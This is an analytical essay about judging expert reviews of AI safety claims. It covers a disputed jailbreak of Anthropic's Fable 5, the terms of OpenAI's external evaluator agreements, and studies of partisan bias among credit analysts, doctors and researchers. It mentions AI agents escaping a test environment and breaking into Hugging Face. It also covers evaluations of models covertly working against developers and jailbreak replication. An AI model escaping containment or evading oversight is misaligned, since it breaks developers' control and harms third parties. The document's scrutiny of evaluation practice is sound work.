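Bug bounties pay people for the flaws they find. This gives the finder a reason to exaggerate a flaw and the company a reason to play it down, but a repeatable test limits how far either can go. Many bounty hunters work under pseudonyms. A company may check a finder's identity before it pays, for instance to comply with sanctions law, but the check has no bearing on whether the flaw exists. Anthropic adopted the same model for jailbreaks after the dispute. In its June 30 account, it announced a programme on HackerOne, a bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable.

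The rule that findings should be judged apart from the reviewer fits Amazon's report well, because Anthropic's engineers did not need to know Amazon's motive to run the test. Kahn wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had decided to test Fable's safeguards at all. Readers could imagine several motives, since Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a large company with its own interests in AI.

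Another jailbreak claim from the same week shows a limit of the rule. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable's restrictions shortly after launch, and posted screenshots. Anthropic responded to the screenshots rather than the hacker's identity, as the profession wants. It said that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. But a screenshot doesn't show how to reproduce a result, and presumably only Anthropic had the records to show which outputs came from Fable, so outsiders still had to take either the hacker's word or the company's.

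### Why a jailbreak is harder to repeat than a software flaw

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. Suppose a reported jailbreak works on one try in ten. A tester who makes ten tries has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of seeing no success, and may wrongly conclude that the report was false. The tester would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A useful jailbreak report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes as well as the prompts.

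The developer can also change the system between tests. Fable was offline until July 1, so until then even an outsider with Amazon's full paper could not have repeated its central test. Fable then returned with a new classifier, so a failed attempt now doesn't show whether the technique worked on the earlier version. Only Anthropic and anyone it gives special access can still test the version that caused the dispute.

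Outsiders could check the comparison with other models much more easily. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that, by Moussouris's account, the researchers had put their requests to three Claude models, including the less capable Opus. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both stayed on sale throughout the dispute, so anyone could have given them insecure code and published the results. That would have tested Anthropic's claim that such output was already widely available, but not its claim that Fable had produced nothing worse.

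### Arguments and testimony

The profession's rule depends on a distinction between argument and testimony. An argument gives the listener reasons she can check. If a mathematician publishes a proof, his motives don't affect whether it is valid. With testimony, the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. If the mathematician says he has found a proof but won't show it, his honesty and competence are the only grounds for believing him, so it is reasonable to ask about both.

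The philosopher Douglas Walton used a similar distinction in his 1998 book *Ad Hominem Arguments* to work out when a personal attack is a fair reply. He rejected the textbook rule that such attacks are always fallacies. A lawyer who shows that a witness has a reason to lie is arguing properly, because the jury has to rely on the witness's word. Walton suggested asking whether the charge is well supported, whether the speaker's character is relevant to the kind of discussion, and whether the critic concludes that listeners should reject the claim or only give it less weight.

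The attack on Moussouris is poorly supported, since nobody has published any evidence for the label. Her politics would be irrelevant to a test that anyone could repeat, but could be relevant to her statements about a paper that readers couldn't see. Even a well-supported label would only justify giving those statements less weight. The attack would be even worse if officials used the label to dismiss anything she might say later, which is known as poisoning the well.

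Whether a finding counts as argument or testimony also depends on the reader. A security engineer can follow a published exploit step by step, but most newspaper readers can't, so for them even a complete technical argument is partly testimony. Publication still helps these readers, because it lets hostile experts check the work. If a finding is public, easy to test and unwelcome to powerful people, and none of their experts has refuted it, a layperson has a good reason to believe it.

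In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use, and the table applies them to the Fable dispute.

| Goldman's evidence | What a lay reader had in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The arguments each side gives | Moussouris published her reasons; the administration gave no public technical account |
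| Agreement from other experts | An open letter from security professionals |
| Others' appraisals of the experts' competence | Moussouris's government appointments and standards work; no named technical expert on the other side |
| Interests and biases | Her record on export controls, Anthropic's choice of her and an unsupported party label; the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic |
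| Track record | Her long experience with software flaws, but less to go on about jailbreaks |

Only one of the five rows concerns a reviewer's politics. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get, because a novice can often check an expert's claim later, even if she could not have worked it out herself. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. By July, readers had a small record of this kind for Moussouris, which was good on what Amazon had observed but poorer on whether Anthropic could block it.

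The dispute also differed from Goldman's case, in which a novice hears from two experts. In June 2026 the public heard from one named expert who had read the paper, and from officials who said they knew better but could not explain why.

### The open letter

The most visible support for Moussouris's position came from an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code. The letter was called "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media, and went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on Sunday, June 14. AI Village, a community that tests the security of AI systems, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it helped draft the letter.

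The letter's main factual claim was that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. They called that work secure code review and thought it should not count as an offensive capability. They also argued that the best Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were only months behind American ones, so the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They wanted the government to lift the order and base future restrictions on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

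The number of signatories grew quickly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 by Sunday evening, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reported 54. Kahn reported about 100 on Monday afternoon, June 15, and Axios reported nearly 150 on Tuesday, June 16. An undated SC Media article listed 126, including at least 26 current and former heads of security, 21 chief executives, an engineer at Google, and the former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency. Google makes competing models, so its engineer had no obvious commercial reason to defend Anthropic, although a precedent for sudden export controls would threaten Google too.

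SC Media also reported criticism from within the profession. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security start-up, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". He may have been referring to its claims that the models are not uniquely good and that defenders have lost "the best models". Both claims can be true if the best model is only slightly better than the next, but then defenders have lost less than the letter suggests.

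Korman criticises the text, and a reader can check his criticism without knowing anything about him. Ottenheimer criticises the signatories, which is fair by Walton's standard because they were asking officials to trust their professional judgement, and people who change their assessment when the policy changes deserve less trust. That criticism would not answer a signatory who had published a test.

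### What the signatures could prove

Moussouris wrote on the Luta Security site that her colleagues "haven't yet read the paper", which she meant as praise for their conviction. She wrote that they would stake their reputations on the belief that "whatever the paper says", it did not justify harming defenders.

If she was right about them, their signatures were no evidence at all about what the paper contained. Goldman gives the reason in a discussion of how much a second believer adds to the first. Suppose X has already asserted a claim H, and Y then agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

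P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

In words, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman's example of a failure is a guru whose followers repeat whatever he says. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, because they would agree whether he was right or wrong. The signatories were not followers, but someone who would sign the paper regardless of its contents is just as likely to sign if it describes a serious jailbreak as if it describes a trivial one. The two probabilities are then equal, so signatures after the first add no evidence.

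The calculation is different if H is the claim that other models can find and fix such flaws. Kahn reports that, according to the letter, security experts were already using other models, including open-source ones, to audit software. Many signatories therefore had their own experience with these models, and they would have been less likely to sign if GPT-5.5 had been useless for the job. They probably used different code and wanted different things from the models. Their agreement is evidence about what was already available, even though press coverage of the letter doesn't mention any signatory publishing a test.

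To judge Amazon's finding, a signatory also had to know what Fable had done. Anthropic had described it publicly on June 12 and Moussouris had talked to reporters the next day, but both were already on one side of the dispute. Stamos had somewhat more information. Axios reported on Tuesday that he had spoken with the technical staffs involved, and he told Axios on the weekend of the letter that Amazon was not claiming it could use Fable to find every flaw in a huge body of code. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from a specialist who had apparently asked the people who would know.

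Another weakness of signature counts is that they leave out the people who declined to sign. A reader who sees 150 names does not know whether the organisers approached 200 specialists or 2,000, or how many refused because they disagreed. A signature also doesn't imply agreement with every sentence. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2024), in *If We Say Yes*, describes open letters as compromises that may become "a maximal statement that no signatory fully believes". The letter is good evidence that many respected specialists thought the order would hurt defenders, but rather weak evidence that each would have defended its claim about superhuman hacking by AI.

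### When the evidence is secret

A White House spokesperson responded that the jailbreak "was very serious" but that the specifics were classified, according to The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter giving the order also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

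The government may have known something that was not in Amazon's paper, in which case Moussouris could have described the paper accurately and still missed the reason for the order. CyberScoop reported that a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable had also alarmed the administration. On June 12 Anthropic said only that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" to be the basis of the order, so it was not yet certain that it had the right document.

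It seems more likely that the paper was the main evidence. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which it understood to concern a single potential jailbreak. In its June 30 account, written after two weeks of joint work with officials and Amazon, Anthropic still traced the order to Amazon's report and mentioned no other finding. But both statements come from Anthropic, which would not be free to say so if it had seen classified evidence.

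Outsiders could not judge the findings apart from the reviewer in this case, because they had no findings to examine. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Everyone else with access seems to have worked for Anthropic, Amazon or the government. The public had to choose between her word and the spokesperson's, and Walton's questions apply to both. Someone who discounts Moussouris for a political loyalty that nobody has shown should discount the spokesperson at least as much, since spokespeople are paid to defend the White House. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat with an interest of his own, told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", and the public record of the earlier contract dispute supports him on that point.

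There can be good reasons for secrecy. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the dispute gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if the technique is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Replication requires publishing the steps, but doing so raises the jailbreak's severity score. Coordinated disclosure normally avoids this problem by fixing the flaw before publication, but Moussouris said that no worthwhile fix existed.

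In this case the argument for secrecy was fairly weak by Monday, June 15, because her post and the press coverage had already revealed the basic technique. Amazon or the government could have released the number of attempts, the success rates and the results for each model without teaching attackers much more. These figures would have given hostile experts something specific to dispute, though outsiders still could not have repeated the test on a model that was offline.

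### Disagreements that a repeated test would not settle

Even if Amazon had published everything and a dozen laboratories had obtained the same output, the laboratories could still have disagreed about how serious it was. Jailbreaks had no agreed severity scale like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is used for ordinary software.

The categories in Anthropic's later post show how the same output can be rated differently. Fable's classifiers should allow fixing simple or already identified flaws, which the company lists as benign use, and block developing exploits, which it lists as high-risk dual use. A script that tests a repair by triggering the flaw could fall into either category. Rerunning the script would not reveal the context, such as who is doing the work and with what authorisation, that Anthropic says separates legitimate from harmful work in the high-risk category.

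Better experiments can replace part of a severity judgement with measurements, such as how much time a jailbroken model saves a skilled attacker. But two honest specialists could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much extra help to attackers is too much.

The letter's strongest factual claim could support opposite policies. The signatories said that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus, could do the same thing as Fable, and concluded that the government should lift its controls on Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, seems to have been worried by a similar thought. According to Fortune (2026), he stressed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs. An official who believed the signatories' claim could just as well have argued for controls on the other models too.

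## The view that who commissions the review matters more than party

The companies and officials who held the evidence against Fable 5 also decided who could see it. A lab in that position picks the reviewer, sets the question, decides what the reviewer may see, and often has a say in what the public gets to read. Any of these can shift the verdict, even if the reviewer is honest and has no politics. On this view, readers should ask who commissioned the review before they ask about the reviewer's party.

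### How a lab can shift an honest verdict

Honest specialists disagree about hard cases, so it matters a great deal who chooses among them. In the earlier example, a verdict of "minor" from one neutral reviewer raised the probability that the flaw was minor from 50% to 82%. Suppose a lab instead privately asks three such reviewers and publicises one who says "minor". Each has a 20% chance of wrongly calling a serious flaw minor, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the flaw is minor, at least one is almost certain to say so. A reader who knew about this practice would therefore put the probability that the flaw is minor at only 67%. With five reviewers it would be 60%, about the same as for the earlier reviewer who half the time said "minor" whatever the flaw. This drop doesn't require any reviewer to be biased, though the figures assume that the reviewers err independently.

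Readers mainly need to know how many reviewers the lab asked, because the power to withhold unfavorable verdicts does not by itself make a published verdict less reliable. If the lab asked only one reviewer and she called the flaw minor, her verdict is worth as much as it would be if the lab had no power to withhold it.

The wording of the question matters too. One reviewer may be asked whether a particular technique gives attackers anything new, and another whether the safeguards would hold for a month against a determined attacker. Both could honestly answer "no" about the same model, but the first answer would make a reassuring headline and the second an alarming one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves much of this to companies. Under its guidance, developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which is a sensible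 aim, but the developer decides what counts as meaningful.

Limits on access weaken a review most when it finds nothing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio reported that it got four and had to narrow its work. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If a tester has a 10% chance of finding a given problem on any day (another invented rate), the chance of finding it is 34% over four days and 88% over 20. The tester could truthfully report finding no problem after either period, but the report would be much less reassuring after four days. SecureBio at least published its terms, so readers can take the short testing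 period into account.

A lab that controls publication can remove the evidence from a review and leave the conclusion in place. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing, and they treated the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, disclosed in its published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A tester who needs that approval may soften the wording without being asked.

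Companies also summarize outside work in their own reports on new models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it includes outside testers' findings in these reports "where possible and relevant", and presumably OpenAI decides what is relevant.

A pilot review in the summer of 2026 had stricter terms in one respect. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The published summary still described several security holes.

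Buck, a researcher at Redwood who writes on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a related practice, in which an assessor sees private facts and publishes a conclusion that depends on them without stating them. He does not mean the term as an insult, since the practice can be the only way to tell the public anything about a company's secrets. But readers then have to rely on the assessor's testimony, which makes the assessor's independence from the company more important.

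### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 12, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the published terms at length, and the table draws mainly on those quotations.

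| Assessor | Question | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; monitoring systems; approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
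| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | No length reported | No specific terms reported |
| Transluce, a research nonprofit | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
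| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | What is going on inside a model during training? | Models in training, through Goodfire's own tools | No length reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors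 can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction limits its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not fully do in the summer. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

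OpenAI also narrowed one of the questions. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including the company's internal incidents, but the agreed work covers a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was "less expansive". Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All four could do excellent work and find nothing alarming, and the public still wouldn't know whether OpenAI was keeping them.

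### Reactions to the terms

Mother Jones, an American magazine, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. It objected that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to and, in many cases, approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also pointed to the earlier review of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outside researchers initially got two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

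The magazine discloses that its parent, the Center for Investigative Reporting, has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. Most of the magazine's main factual points match the published terms, but its account of the METR agreement is less fair. It quotes "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" as evidence of vagueness but omits OpenAI's statement, in the same sentence, that METR would independently set its priorities within those limits. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) also reports that METR will have room to decide what to investigate and how.

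OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same internal resources its own researchers use, enough to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed with five other companies in September. OpenAI told public radio that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors have made modest claims. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. In October, METR had written that experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

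There are good reasons for some of the limits. Companies fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR's post on confidentiality (2026) describes six levels of secrecy it uses to prevent leaks, with staff using codenames for the most sensitive work on unreleased models. OpenAI also compares better with other companies than with Altman's promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published before these agreements, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its diverse outside testing.

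Critics who mark a company down for every restriction it admits may lead other companies to admit fewer. Buck discusses a similar problem, where giving companies bad scores for missing access encourages them to open up but means nobody can take the scores at face value. AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies on safety, once gave Google a low security score because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the rating less credible as a result.

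### Money and careers

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment, and told CNBC (2026) that it took none for its assessment of the Hugging Face attack. Donations fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Donors can also create pressure, since a group whose supporters fear AI might lose some of them if it reports good news.

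Refusing fees doesn't end a reviewer's dependence on AI companies. METR has disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. If a company shut it out, METR could still test American models after release, but it would lose the early access and internal records that make its work unusual. METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it discloses any conflict it can't remove.

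Other evaluators have more money at stake. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, and Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire's owners value their independence, but they still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if they might one day sell to it.

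Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem goes beyond fees, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will keep getting work. The pressure varies between organisations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says Redwood depends little on official relationships with AI developers, so losing them would be a setback but would not threaten its survival.

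Jobs can have a similar effect. The field is small, and NPR notes that evaluators can have personal connections to the companies they assess. A reviewer who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to go easy on it, while a former employee may bring inside knowledge, old friendships or a grievance. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the sharper critics, left OpenAI and now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

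### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed the two employees' account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

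The two accounts may be compatible. If the employees gave evaluators information that OpenAI had not cleared, the company could call this a breach of policy and the employees could call it cooperation with a safety review. Outsiders can't tell which description is fairer without knowing what the employees shared, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

The dismissals could affect later reviews whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is one former employee's secondhand account, but if it is even partly true, Apollo's interviews will be less informative, because approved employees may say only what they know is safe. The assessors could then miss the problem even if they report every interview accurately.

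All three former employees criticised the November terms. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni said he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise.

### The Fable 5 appraisal

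Katie Moussouris had fewer financial ties to the company that commissioned her review than many professional evaluators have. She said Anthropic was not paying her, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that she depended on it for future access. But Anthropic chose her, gave her Amazon's paper in private and published no terms for the work. Readers of her post did not know the agreed questions or the main limits on her access, which readers of Apollo's reports will at least know about Apollo's work.

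The choice of document probably shaped the reviewer's verdict more than any restriction on publication did. The paper covered only flaws that were easy to find, so she could judge it correctly without addressing the government's worry about flaws that are harder to find.

Her interviews and long post suggest she had a good deal of freedom to publish. But her conclusions suited Anthropic, so nobody saw what would have happened if they had been unfavorable. Anthropic had not publicly committed to releasing her verdict if she privately called the flaw serious.

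None of this shows that Anthropic shopped around for a favourable reviewer. A reader might think there is a one in five chance that it asked five neutral reviewers and publicised one who said "minor", and a four in five chance that it asked only her. Under the invented rates, that reader should still see a 76% chance that the flaw was minor, given her verdict. The figure would be the same if the reader instead saw a one in five chance that she leaned towards "minor" herself. Suspecting the commissioner therefore weakens the verdict no more than suspecting the reviewer does, if both suspicions are equally speculative. The stronger reason to worry about Anthropic's role is that everyone agrees it picked her, while nobody has published evidence for the party label. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt with a few sentences about whom it approached and what it asked.

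### When a lab picks a reviewer with a known leaning

Defenders of the political objection can reply that the two worries compound, because a lab that can predict reviewers' answers from their past statements doesn't need to ask five reviewers and hide four of the answers. Suppose one specialist in five leans towards "minor", as in the earlier table. If somebody picks the reviewer at random, the reader can be 76% confident that her "minor" is right. If the lab picks someone it knows leans that way, the figure falls to 61%, even though the specialists as a group are no more biased than before.

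A reviewer's leaning can also make the lab's other powers more effective. A reviewer who expects a flaw to be minor may be less likely to notice that the question is narrow or to ask for missing evidence. A sceptical reviewer might refuse to give a verdict until the lab let her run more tests.

This reply is a good reason to look at a reviewer's known opinions, but it gives less support to a complaint about party. Anthropic wanted to persuade a Republican administration, so choosing someone for being a Democrat would have been an odd strategy. Moussouris's public opposition to export controls on security tools would have been a more useful reason to choose her. But if she received the paper before the order, as she hints in her own post, Anthropic may simply have wanted an expert on handling software flaws. Its reasons would matter much less if someone else had chosen the reviewer.

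## Whether politics or the client sways expert judgement more

Readers of an outside review may suspect that the reviewer's politics or the client who commissioned it swayed the verdict. Researchers have tested both possibilities on experts in other fields. They have compared credit analysts, doctors and social scientists with different politics, and have run experiments on psychologists and pollution auditors who worked on different terms. The evidence on clients has a large advantage because experimenters can randomly assign experts to clients but not to political parties. A gap between Democratic and Republican experts may therefore come from something else that differs between them.

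### Political questions and ordinary ones

One way to reduce this problem is to watch what the same kind of expert does when the presidency changes hands. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2019), in *Partisan Professionals*, did this with analysts at the three big credit rating agencies, who grade how likely companies are to repay their debts. They matched analysts' names to voter registration records from Illinois, New Jersey and New York City. That gave them 557 analysts, who rated 1,984 American firms between 2000 and 2018. In simplified form, they estimated

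rating change = firm-and-quarter effect + agency-and-quarter effect + party effect + β × mismatch.

"Mismatch" is 1 if the analyst belongs to a different party from the president, and 0 otherwise. The firm-and-quarter effect controls for anything that happened to the company that quarter, so the regression compares analysts rating the same firm at the same time. The party effect controls for any lasting difference between Democratic and Republican analysts. β is the extra amount by which analysts lower their ratings when the president is from the other party.

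Kempf and Tsoutsoura estimate that credit analysts who don't support the president's party lower ratings by about 0.013 notches more per quarter than analysts who do, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BB to BB–. Over a four-year term this adds up to 0.21 notches, or roughly one extra one-notch downgrade for every five firms. The effect on any one rating is small, but it still costs firms money because investors seemed to react to these downgrades about as strongly as to any others. They estimate that replacing an aligned analyst with a misaligned one lowers a firm's market value by $89 million to $107 million over a presidential term.

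Kempf and Tsoutsoura found no gap at firms whose business hardly rises and falls with the economy. The gap was larger when the public was more divided about economic conditions, and it opened sharply around the 2016 election, whose result few people expected. In Kempf and Tsoutsoura's survey, Democratic and Republican analysts also disagreed strikingly about the state of the economy. The researchers conclude that the analysts held different beliefs about how the president's policies would affect companies.

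The main weakness of the study of rating analysts is that only about 46% of those in the New York and Chicago offices could be matched to a voter record, and the others may be less partisan. A committee also makes the final decision on each rating, which may reduce the effect of one analyst's leaning. A gap between two groups of analysts doesn't show which group was wrong.

Doctors offer a more direct comparison, since the same doctor deals with political and ordinary questions. Hersh and Goldenberg (2016), in *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues*, surveyed primary care doctors whose party registration they knew, but didn't tell the doctors this. According to The Journalist's Resource, they searched the voter records of more than 20,000 doctors in 29 states, approached 1,529 and used 233 responses. Each doctor read nine short patient descriptions,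 rated each problem's seriousness on a 10-point scale, and said how likely they were to give particular advice. Three cases concerned marijuana, abortion and the storage of guns at home, while others concerned matters such as smoking, obesity and depression.

Republican doctors were more worried about marijuana and abortion, and Democratic doctors about guns. Collins reports in *How Personal Politics Enter Your Doctor's Office* that the two groups' ratings of how serious these issues were differed by about one point. They largely agreed on the remaining cases, though Republicans were slightly more likely to discuss the health risks of alcohol and cigarettes.

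Only about 20% of the doctors replied, and more Democrats than Republicans did, as MinnPost (2016) notes. They also described how they would treat imaginary patients. Hersh and Goldenberg controlled for age, gender and religiosity but told Infectious Disease News (2016) that they could not identify the root cause of the gap. The survey would give the same result whether a doctor joined the Republican Party because he opposed abortion or came to oppose abortion because he was a Republican.

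A later experiment suggests that one word can make a technical question political. In *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed participants a study that had found no evidence that a drug worked against COVID-19. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the sample was 592 critical care physicians and 900 laypeople, surveyed between April 2020 and April 2022. Some participants read that the drug was ivermectin, which had become a partisan cause in the United States, while others read about the same study without the drug's name. Partisans judged the evidence differently when they knew the name.

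Questions can also become political during an expert's career. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office* describes research on how aggressively doctors treat patients near the end of life. Republican and Democratic doctors diverged from the mid-2000s, when the parties were fighting over health policy. The research covers care patients received, so it avoids the problem of imaginary cases, but it is uncertain why the doctors diverged.

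### Judgements with room to choose

Politics may also have more influence where a question leaves the expert many choices. Statistical analysis usually involves many choices, because the analyst decides which years, countries and variables to include. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and the same question, whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The organisers had already asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy.

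Of the political studies, Borjas and Breznau's working paper is the closest to a case in which several reviewers read one security report. It describes 1,253 statistical models, whose estimates of immigration's effect on support for social programmes ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The researchers had also scored one another's methods, and teams with strong views on either side got lower scores. Borjas and Breznau concluded that ideology affects results through choices about research design.

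Borjas and Breznau's finding of ideological bias is now in serious doubt. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers and traced them to a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded one variable in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, and those data points contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl report that the association isn't robust once the error is corrected. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, goes further and suggests that the experiment could be taken as evidence of no detectable bias.

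That reading may be too strong, since 71 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. But the association depends on how four teams are coded, so it is a poor basis for claims about experts in general, and no effect size from this experiment deserves much weight at present. Auspurg and Brüderl could find the problem because the experiment's data were public.

Psychology provides a broader test, because psychologists are mostly liberal and critics have long suspected that this weakens their research. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020) examined 194 articles whose studies other researchers had later tried to repeat. Doctoral students in psychology, and then a sample of Americans recruited online, rated how liberal or conservative each article's findings were. If liberal bias were producing false results,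 the liberal findings should have failed to replicate more often.

Research slanted towards one political side did not replicate less well than research slanted towards the other. Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* explains that the team that tested this included researchers with opposing expectations and published its analysis plan before it touched the data. The team did find a hint that strongly slanted work of either kind replicates less well. The British Psychological Society gives the difference as 34% using students' ratings of slant and 6% using the public's, so its size remains uncertain.

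For this question, the study's main weakness is that Reinero and his colleagues rated the findings, not the people who produced them. In comments reported by PsyPost, they say psychologists' politics is "not tightly coupled" with the slant of the literature, which means that an expert's politics is a poor predictor of the slant of a particular result. They also caution that the 194 articles do not represent the whole field, because the team could include only studies that somebody had tried to repeat.

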